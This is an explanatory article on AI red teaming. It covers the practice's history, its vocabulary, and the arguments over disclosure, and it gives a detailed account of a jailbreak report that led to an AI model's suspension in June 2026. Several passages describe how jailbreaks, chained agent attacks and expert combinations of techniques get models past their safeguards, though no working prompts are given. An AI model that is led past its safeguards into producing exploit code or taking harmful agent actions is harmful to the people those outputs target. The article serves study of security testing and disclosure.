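# The controversy over red teaming AI: whether adversarial testing spreads exploits, slows deployment or gives false assurance

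## What AI red teaming is and what its critics object to

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with or without its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. Many AI companies do this in-house before and after they release a model, and government institutes in Britain and the United States do it too. Critics disagree about what is wrong with the practice. Some think it gives working attacks to people who will misuse them, some that it delays useful products, and some that it lets companies call a system safe on weak evidence.

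### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red meant the Soviet Union. The point was to find bad assumptions in one's own plan by having someone seriously argue the enemy's side. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon created training centres to teach officers this kind of dissent.

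The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency used red teams on classified systems. The job in that field is fairly well defined. While a "blue team" defends a particular network or building, the red team breaks in as a real intruder would and then reports how it did so.

AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" and use it more loosely. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that attacking a chatbot may involve no hacking. The tester types ordinary sentences and sees whether the model produces something its developer meant it to withhold. Some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to red teaming in the security sense. The emphasis also moved from security (defence against intruders) towards safety (preventing harm from a system's misuse or malfunction). When CSET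 brought together testers from universities, government and industry in December 2024, they generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods and had no settled best practices. However, CSET (2025) records that some practitioners count testing as red teaming even when nobody plays an adversary.

Majumdar and colleagues object that most AI red teams receive a finished model and look for flaws in it, whereas a military red team could question a whole plan, including whether to carry it out. The term "red teaming" now covers more kinds of testing than it did in computer security, but it usually leaves out the broader questioning that military red teams did.

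The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, with the White House as a co-host. The organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, counts 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages (the headline rounds up the message count). Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 challenges against models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Some tasks were innocuous, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic error or say that a made-up ocean exists. Judges reviewed 2,702 submissions, and ITPro Today reported in 2024 that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into falsehoods. The exercise could not rank the models. According to the organisers' report, reprinted in part in OODA Loop's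 *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not label conversations by vendor, and some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a smaller, more formal sequel in 2024, in which 495 participants wrote 200 "flaw reports" on a single model, OLMo, and earned $7,400 in bounties.

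### The vocabulary, on a harmless example

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that discusses detective novels and must never reveal the murderer. A *safeguard* is anything that helps stop the chatbot from revealing it. The library might train the model to decline questions about who the murderer is, or monitor accounts and suspend readers who repeatedly ask. It might also add a *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that reads each question and draft answer and blocks those that appear to seek or contain spoilers.

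Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones, and developers choose which mistake they prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, keeps a "safety margin" by setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. In the library example, this would mean refusing to discuss any last chapter at all. If a student asked how many pages the last chapter has, the refusal would be a *false positive*.

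A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A *narrow jailbreak* might make the chatbot name the murderer in one particular novel but no other, while a *universal jailbreak* would work for every novel in the catalogue. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most worrying and typically rates narrow ones as low to moderate severity, because their narrow scope limits what an attacker can do.

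The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden result. If a tester tries a jailbreak 100 times and the chatbot gives the murderer away in 12 of them, the rate is 12%. The rate depends on what the judge counts, such as whether a heavy hint is enough, and it describes a single try, while a real attacker can usually try again. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 72% for *p* = 0.12 and ten tries. This formula is only a rough guide because real tries are seldom independent. A prompt that failed once may keep failing, and a monitored account may be shut down before the tenth attempt. Still, a rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the tester allowed.

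A reader who finds such a jailbreak can disclose it in two ways. Under *coordinated disclosure*, she tells the library first, gives it an agreed time to fix the chatbot, such as a month, and then publishes. Under *full disclosure*, she publishes the details the same day, so the library and everyone else learn of the flaw at the same time.

### Four activities under one name

Much confusion about red teaming comes from people using the term for work that answers different questions.

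Most of the DEF CON contestants were probing for harmful answers. In this kind of testing, people use the model much as an ordinary user would and try to draw out falsehoods, prejudice or abuse. They collect the bad answers, but somebody has decided beforehand what counts as bad. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current practice favours harms that are easy to measure, suit regulatory compliance or have already caused public controversy.

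Testers who try to jailbreak a model's safeguards assume that the blocked content is harmful and measure how well the safeguards hold. From May to August 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had built against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that universal attacks still existed towards the end of that period, but that finding one took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. AISI concluded that monitoring would probably catch a malicious user who tried the same. Such a result shows how hard jailbreaks are to find and how likely attackers are to be detected, but it does not show that no jailbreak exists.

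People who measure dangerous capabilities want to know what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards. Refusals obscure the answer, so a developer may supply a "helpful-only" version of the model with certain guardrails removed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports results of this kind from a suite of hacking challenges against real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top "elite" tier. These scores show how much damage a failed safeguard might allow, but not how likely the safeguard is to fail. CSET found that people often use "red teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, which can lead readers to confuse the two measurements.

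Finally, some red teams attack the whole product, including the software around the model, its connections to other services and the accounts it can reach. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) describes how a team at Microsoft has done this at some scale. An attack can do more harm when the product can act as well as talk. OpenAI writes that a successful attack on its browser agent could in principle forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files, and the company runs automated attackers against the agent to find such openings before others do.

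A good result in one of these activities does not guarantee a good result in another. During the work on biological safeguards, AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. A tester who examined only the model and its classifiers, each separately, could have missed them.

### Who does the attacking

In-house teams have the earliest and fullest access, but they work for the company whose product they test. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) lists the usual complaints about them: they know too much about the system to test it blind, they use the developer's list of harms rather than one users might write, and their members are too much alike. Contractors bring in outside staff, though the developer still sets the task. People in the field also use the term "red teaming" differently. In the interviews behind *Organization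 Matters* (2025), people at outsourcing firms described their job as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while a risk manager likened red teaming to content moderation done in advance.

Government institutes test from outside the company but depend on its cooperation. AISI, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For the work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. These conditions make testing faster, but no criminal would have them, so some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for an ordinary attacker to reach.

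Independent researchers and members of the public usually have the same access as any customer, unless a company gives them more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that outside teams struggle with limited access but can find things that insiders miss. Companies often combine several of these groups. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

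### What happens to a finding

In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, was testing the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. The team then got past those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

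OpenAI does not say whether CAISI then ran the attack again. Retesting is a separate step, needed because a repair can miss variants of the attack or break something else, and Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming without this follow-through becomes a performance. AISI did retest in its work with OpenAI. It probed a prototype, then probed again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, with meetings roughly every week. This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes to the product, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and further training for classifiers.

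OpenAI publicly disclosed the ChatGPT Agent flaws on September 12, 2025, in an outline that gave the possible damage, the success rate and the speed of the fix, but no instructions for repeating the attack. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short notice from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirmed the collaboration two weeks later and added no technical detail. Developers like this form of coordinated disclosure, in which the company learns of the flaws first and the public later gets a summary, here written by the company itself.

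Other findings are never published. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get the model to answer all five questions in a biological-safety challenge. Applicants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the scheme into a standing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. A winner may have found something important about a widely used product but will not be free to tell anyone outside the programme.

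### Three objections that pull apart

One objection to red teaming is that it *spreads exploits*, because anyone who reads a published attack can use it, including people who could never have devised it. Another is that it causes *delay*, because testing and the caution it prompts keep useful systems from people who would benefit and block harmless requests. Anthropic made a version of this objection when a jailbreak report led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A third objection is that red teaming gives *false assurance*, which some critics call "security theater", because a sign-off, a statement that testing found a system fit for release, inspires more confidence than the tests can justify.

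These critics want different things. Those who worry about exploits want less openness, but can accept any amount of private testing. Those who worry about delay want less testing, or at least fewer findings that can hold up a release. Those who worry about false assurance often want more or better testing by people the developer does not control.

Addressing one complaint can therefore worsen another. The non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's bounty keeps a biological jailbreak away from people who might use it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the company judged the entries or what it did about them. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned gives a jailbreak the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A researcher who publishes a flaw thus raises its severity score even though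 the flaw has not changed, but her publication may be the only reason anyone outside the company knows about it.

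## How a jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched it off for every customer on June 12, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards and the US government restricted its export. The model returned on July 1. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and whether the company had refused to fix it. Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic, a security specialist Anthropic showed it to, and anonymous officials, so parts of the story remain uncertain.

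### What testers found before the release

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public two months after judging that kind of model too dangerous for public release. In April it had given Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations that would use it to repair their own systems, under a programme named Project Glasswing. In June it released the successor to the Glasswing partners as Mythos 5 and to everyone as Fable 5, the same underlying model with much heavier safeguards.

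According to Anthropic's launch post, classifiers check Fable 5's traffic for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said it had accepted some false positives to release the model quickly.

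The thousands of hours of red teaming before the launch went mostly well for Anthropic. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One of the company's partners tried single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads the red team at AISI, the British institute, as writing on launch day that his colleagues had a jailbreak for single questions "within a few hours of access". After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task in which the model used software tools.

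The partner had used techniques that were already public, which Anthropic could have prepared for, while AISI's team developed its own. A perfect score against known jailbreaks therefore did not show that a skilled team would fail. Anthropic mentioned AISI's progress in the launch post and claimed only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak so far. It said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, but it hoped to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers in time. Partly for that purpose, it began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days.

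According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified government officials of the upcoming release several times and they had not objected. Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval. People with knowledge of the discussions told the New York Times that the Commerce Department had also reviewed and tested the model without finding significant concerns, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

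### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon was an odd source for the report that took Fable 5 offline, because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. In tests in the days after the release, Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. It is unclear whose idea the tests were. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but she could not establish whether this explained the tests.

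Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as is usual in coordinated disclosure, but it then told the government too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was handling the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could endanger banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the Fable jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

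At about 1 p.m. on Friday, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. People on Anthropic's side say the officials cited a national security threat and gave no details. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying it now needed a licence to supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Supplying them without one would risk criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. According to Axios' *How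 the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models down, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

Nolan describes the order as the first time the US has used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### Did Anthropic refuse?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's case on X the next day. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, "Dario refused", and the government imposed the controls reluctantly and only after that refusal. He also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, saying that the company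 had always said safety must come first but had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

Sacks had clashed with Anthropic for months, and he based his account on conversations with people inside and outside the administration. But serving officials said much the same anonymously, and there is a reasonable argument behind the anger. Anthropic had said publicly that the model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Within days of the release, one of its investors showed officials a case in which the safeguards had failed, and Anthropic responded that the case did not matter much. Officials who could not settle the technical question quickly had some reason to want the model offline while they looked into it. A source familiar with the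 government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened had Anthropic "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

In a statement published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. A person with knowledge of Amodei's calls told the New York Times that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

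Sacks's sentence combines two requests, to withdraw the model and to fix the jailbreak. Accounts roughly agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that the company kept it online until the letter came. They conflict on whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a source's claim that Anthropic's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything", while a source close to the company said that it never refused. Anthropic could have withdrawn the model within the 90-minute deadline, but it probably could not have fixed the jailbreak in that time, because its eventual repair involved training a new classifier, work it described more than two weeks later.

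Accounts differ on how easily the White House could reach Anthropic's leaders that Friday. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied that there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) later reported that, according to Anthropic, Amodei himself took an hour and a quarter.

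The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to a telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the company off when asked. Albergotti's source said suspicion of a China-linked group's access to Mythos partly motivated the order, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, although the New York Times was told that NSA officials had no part in Friday's decision. The Pentagon had also been fighting Anthropic since the winter over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

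In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary whose bureau administers export controls, made the most formal statement about the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and had needed no review by other departments. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. If Kessler is right, Amazon's report was one influence among several, and the case does not show that a jailbreak report alone can take a leading model off the market.

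### How much the jailbreak unlocked

After the shutdown, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of which it describes as less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tried eight models on the one piece of exploit code, and all of them, including its small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In these cases, therefore, the jailbreak would have given an attacker nothing that weaker models did not already offer.

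The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its first statement, on June 12, mentioned the minor vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. But people with other interests agreed with the main point. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 also had the capabilities it highlighted. Cybersecurity experts made the same argument in an open letter to the administration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and the specialist Anthropic had shown the report to, told Axios that the model had done what it was meant to do for people defending their systems. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

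A senior official, by contrast, told Fox Business that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. No published evidence supports this. Anthropic's comparison doesn't quite refute the claim either, because it covers what the model produced in Amazon's report, while the official was talking about what the technique could reach. The difference matters because a method that yields trivial results at first could yield worse ones after a couple more days of work. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 began with answers to single questions, and two days later it could sometimes get through several steps of an attack.

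Anthropic responded that the technique got through only the classifiers' safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless. It reported seeing no sign of abilities unique to Mythos-class models after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. That is fairly good evidence that the finding was minor. The evidence would be stronger if CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had published its own assessment of how far the technique could go.

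### The repair and the terms of return

By Sunday, June 14, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. The talks went badly at first and had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many specialists in AI security say no one knows how to build these, and Anthropic had said so when it released the model.

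The administration later eased its demands, and on June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public version, therefore came back first, but only for organisations that the government had approved.

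For Fable 5, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks variants or unrelated jailbreaks.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot compare this disruption with the benefit. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, by Anthropic's own comparison, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests. If that comparison is right, the benefit looks small, because users may get much the same help from a slightly weaker model unless Opus's own safeguards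 block the request.

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first round of changes not good enough, which led to further fixes. Both accounts can be true, since testers may consider the safeguards strong overall and still reject a particular change. However, Anthropic itself reported the praise, which also covered the original safeguards in place when the Commerce Department forced the model offline.

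Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Cyber Security News reports that in his letter, Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

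Anthropic made more detailed promises of its own. For models that advance the frontier in areas that matter to national security, it promised to give government testers expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with them. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, provide new safeguards for independent testing, share its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and supply computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic had already given the government a chance to test Fable 5 before its release, so it is doubtful that more access would have prevented the June crisis. A prior agreement on which jailbreaks justify a recall might have helped more.

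### What each camp could take from the episode

People who worry that red teaming spreads exploits can point out that this finding went from Amazon to Anthropic and to officials, and that Anthropic closed the gap without anyone publishing instructions. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not learn what evidence the government had. The secrecy also meant that customers who lost the model could not judge whether the reason was a good one, and that the outside expert most often quoted on the report had seen it because one of the parties showed it to her.

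The episode most helps those who argue that red teaming slows deployment. Hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, lost access to a model for almost three weeks over a flaw that gave attackers little or nothing new. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. In early July OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also on hold while the company held daily technical talks about its release. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Outside testers could become less open too. Amazon employees were soon joking that their company had "snitched", and the next firm to find a minor flaw may hesitate to report it to a cabinet secretary.

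However, the red teaming itself delayed very little. Fable 5 had already been through its tests and was on sale. The government stopped it because it had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one and already distrusted Anthropic. Someone who favours caution could add that customers lost Anthropic's best model but could still use its others. On that view, three weeks without Fable 5 was an acceptable loss for finding out that the jailbreak was harmless, given how bad it would have been to guess wrong.

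The Commerce Department's review is a good example for critics who say that testing gives false assurance. The department's testers found no significant concerns before the release, but it then forced the model offline within four days. Afterwards, if Anthropic reports CAISI correctly, the department's own experts called the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Either the first review missed something important or the department issued the order for a reason other than the quality of the safeguards. In both cases, the public could have learned little from the review about whether the model would stay on the market. Anthropic's published claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak was more reliable, and was still true on June 30. But a customer could easily have read "thousands of hours" of testing as a promise that nobody would get past the safeguards, and Amazon's researchers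 did so within two days.

That speed also supports the case for letting more outsiders test models. Amazon found a gap that the pre-release testers had either missed or not thought worth closing, and Anthropic closed the gap once it learned that officials cared about it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of the model directly to the company.

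## The case for keeping attack methods private

People who worry that red teaming spreads exploits want testers to report every flaw to developers but not to publish working attacks. They argue that, with AI, a published attack may often help criminals more than it helps the people who build defences.

### GPT-2 and the borrowed analogy

The debate began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, and declined to release the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company released a much smaller version and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that few would do so at first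 and that the field would have time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to 1.5 billion. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company meanwhile gave four outside institutions access for research and watched online forums for signs of misuse. Some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage that followed OpenAI's announcement, but they showed little technical understanding. With the final release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show whether the delay helped, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing.

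Critics used the same comparison to computer security against OpenAI. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that an attacker could do it too. One of them said that security researchers often keep a software flaw private for only about a month. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to such tools to guard against them, as they do in information security.

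In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that publishing software flaws often improves security because of particular facts about software, and that nobody had shown those facts hold for AI. They proposed checking whether each one does. Their examples are mostly fake text and fake voices, but the same questions apply to jailbreaks.

### What an attacker gains

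Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, which they call "counterfactual possession". Attackers may discover a flaw themselves or learn of it from each other. New software bugs appear constantly, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so a criminal may well know about a bug before anyone publishes it.

The case for keeping jailbreaks private gets stronger as safeguards improve. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that every frontier model was still vulnerable, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Secrecy protects very little when a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, but publishing one that took a specialist 7 hours gives amateurs a method they might never have found.

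Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers decide whether to publish by asking what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision, because if everyone reasoned that way, everyone would publish.

Publishing an attack method helps attackers only if they can use what they read. A description of a software bug may be useless to someone who cannot program, while finished exploit code may require almost no skill. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who were already close to discovering it, while ready-made tools help people with much less ability. Many jailbreaks are closer to tools, because they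 consist of text that anyone can copy.

An experiment at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, suggests how much an expert's knowledge can improve attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined mostly public techniques at random into 1,000 attacks on the model Grok 4.5. They found 63 universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the test requests in one or more dangerous subjects. An experienced red-teamer then chose 500 combinations by hand, and 385 were universal. The share of universal jailbreaks rose from about 6% to 77%, largely because the expert knew which techniques tend to work, and a detailed write-up would give everyone that knowledge.

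### Whether anyone can defend against it

Publishing an attack is harder to justify when few outsiders can help defend against it. When a researcher publishes a software bug, the vendor can repair it, security firms can look for attacks that use it, customers can check their own systems, and outsiders can write the repair if the program is open-source. But only the developer of a closed AI model can retrain it or change its classifiers, so a private report reaches nearly everyone who can fix that model. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and may discover the relevant insight without help. The argument is weaker for research on new kinds of safeguard, since outsiders can contribute if they know what they are defending against.

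The case for keeping an attack private depends largely on whether the weakness can be fixed. Programmers can often patch a software bug within weeks, and the patch removes it completely. Software researchers usually wait for the patch before publishing, because attackers can act quickly once a flaw is public. In 2022 the security firm Rapid7 reported that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Researchers who find a jailbreak might wait indefinitely for a fix. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that a weakness may run through a whole language model, so that removing it would take prohibitively expensive retraining.

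Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a jailbreak discovered on one model was more likely to work on another when it was strong on the first and when the two models represented text in similar ways internally. They concluded that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in these representations, as well as gaps in safety training. If they are right, a developer who blocks one jailbreak leaves its cause in place.

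Some advocates of careful disclosure are more optimistic. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that people who find one lack a safe way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has seen many jailbreaks. The two views are compatible if a "fix" means blocking the reported attack, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. A summary by the American think tank CNAS (2026) supports this reading. By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they had found narrower ones. AISI developed a new method of attack the following month.

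Such fixes can also have drawbacks that software patches usually don't, like the extra false positives from Anthropic's new classifier. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar case, in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up.

Finally, a fix has to reach everyone who is exposed. Software often updates itself over the internet, and a website's owner can repair it for all visitors at once. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise respond to a jailbreak by changing the classifier for every customer the same day, and may also catch attackers by monitoring accounts.

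The analogy fails when one method works on several companies' models. If one company blocks it, the rest stay exposed, and an attacker can move to the weakest. But a method that works on one model may not work on another. Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models and found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

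Open-weight models are harder still to fix, because their developers cannot recall or patch downloaded copies. Shevlane and Dafoe give a comparable example from locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of his own field, where vendors can send out a repair. The problem may be growing, since CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. However, Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Attackers may therefore need little help from a published jailbreak, so keeping methods private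 offers less protection here than the lack of a patch would suggest.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would worsen misuse in "a significant fraction of cases", and would do so more often in AI than in computer security.

### When the answer itself is dangerous

A jailbreak usually becomes less useful once the developer has blocked it, but a correct answer to a question about making a biological or chemical weapon remains just as useful. If a tester publishes such an answer to prove that a jailbreak works, readers can use it without the jailbreak or the model, and fixing the model will not prevent that.

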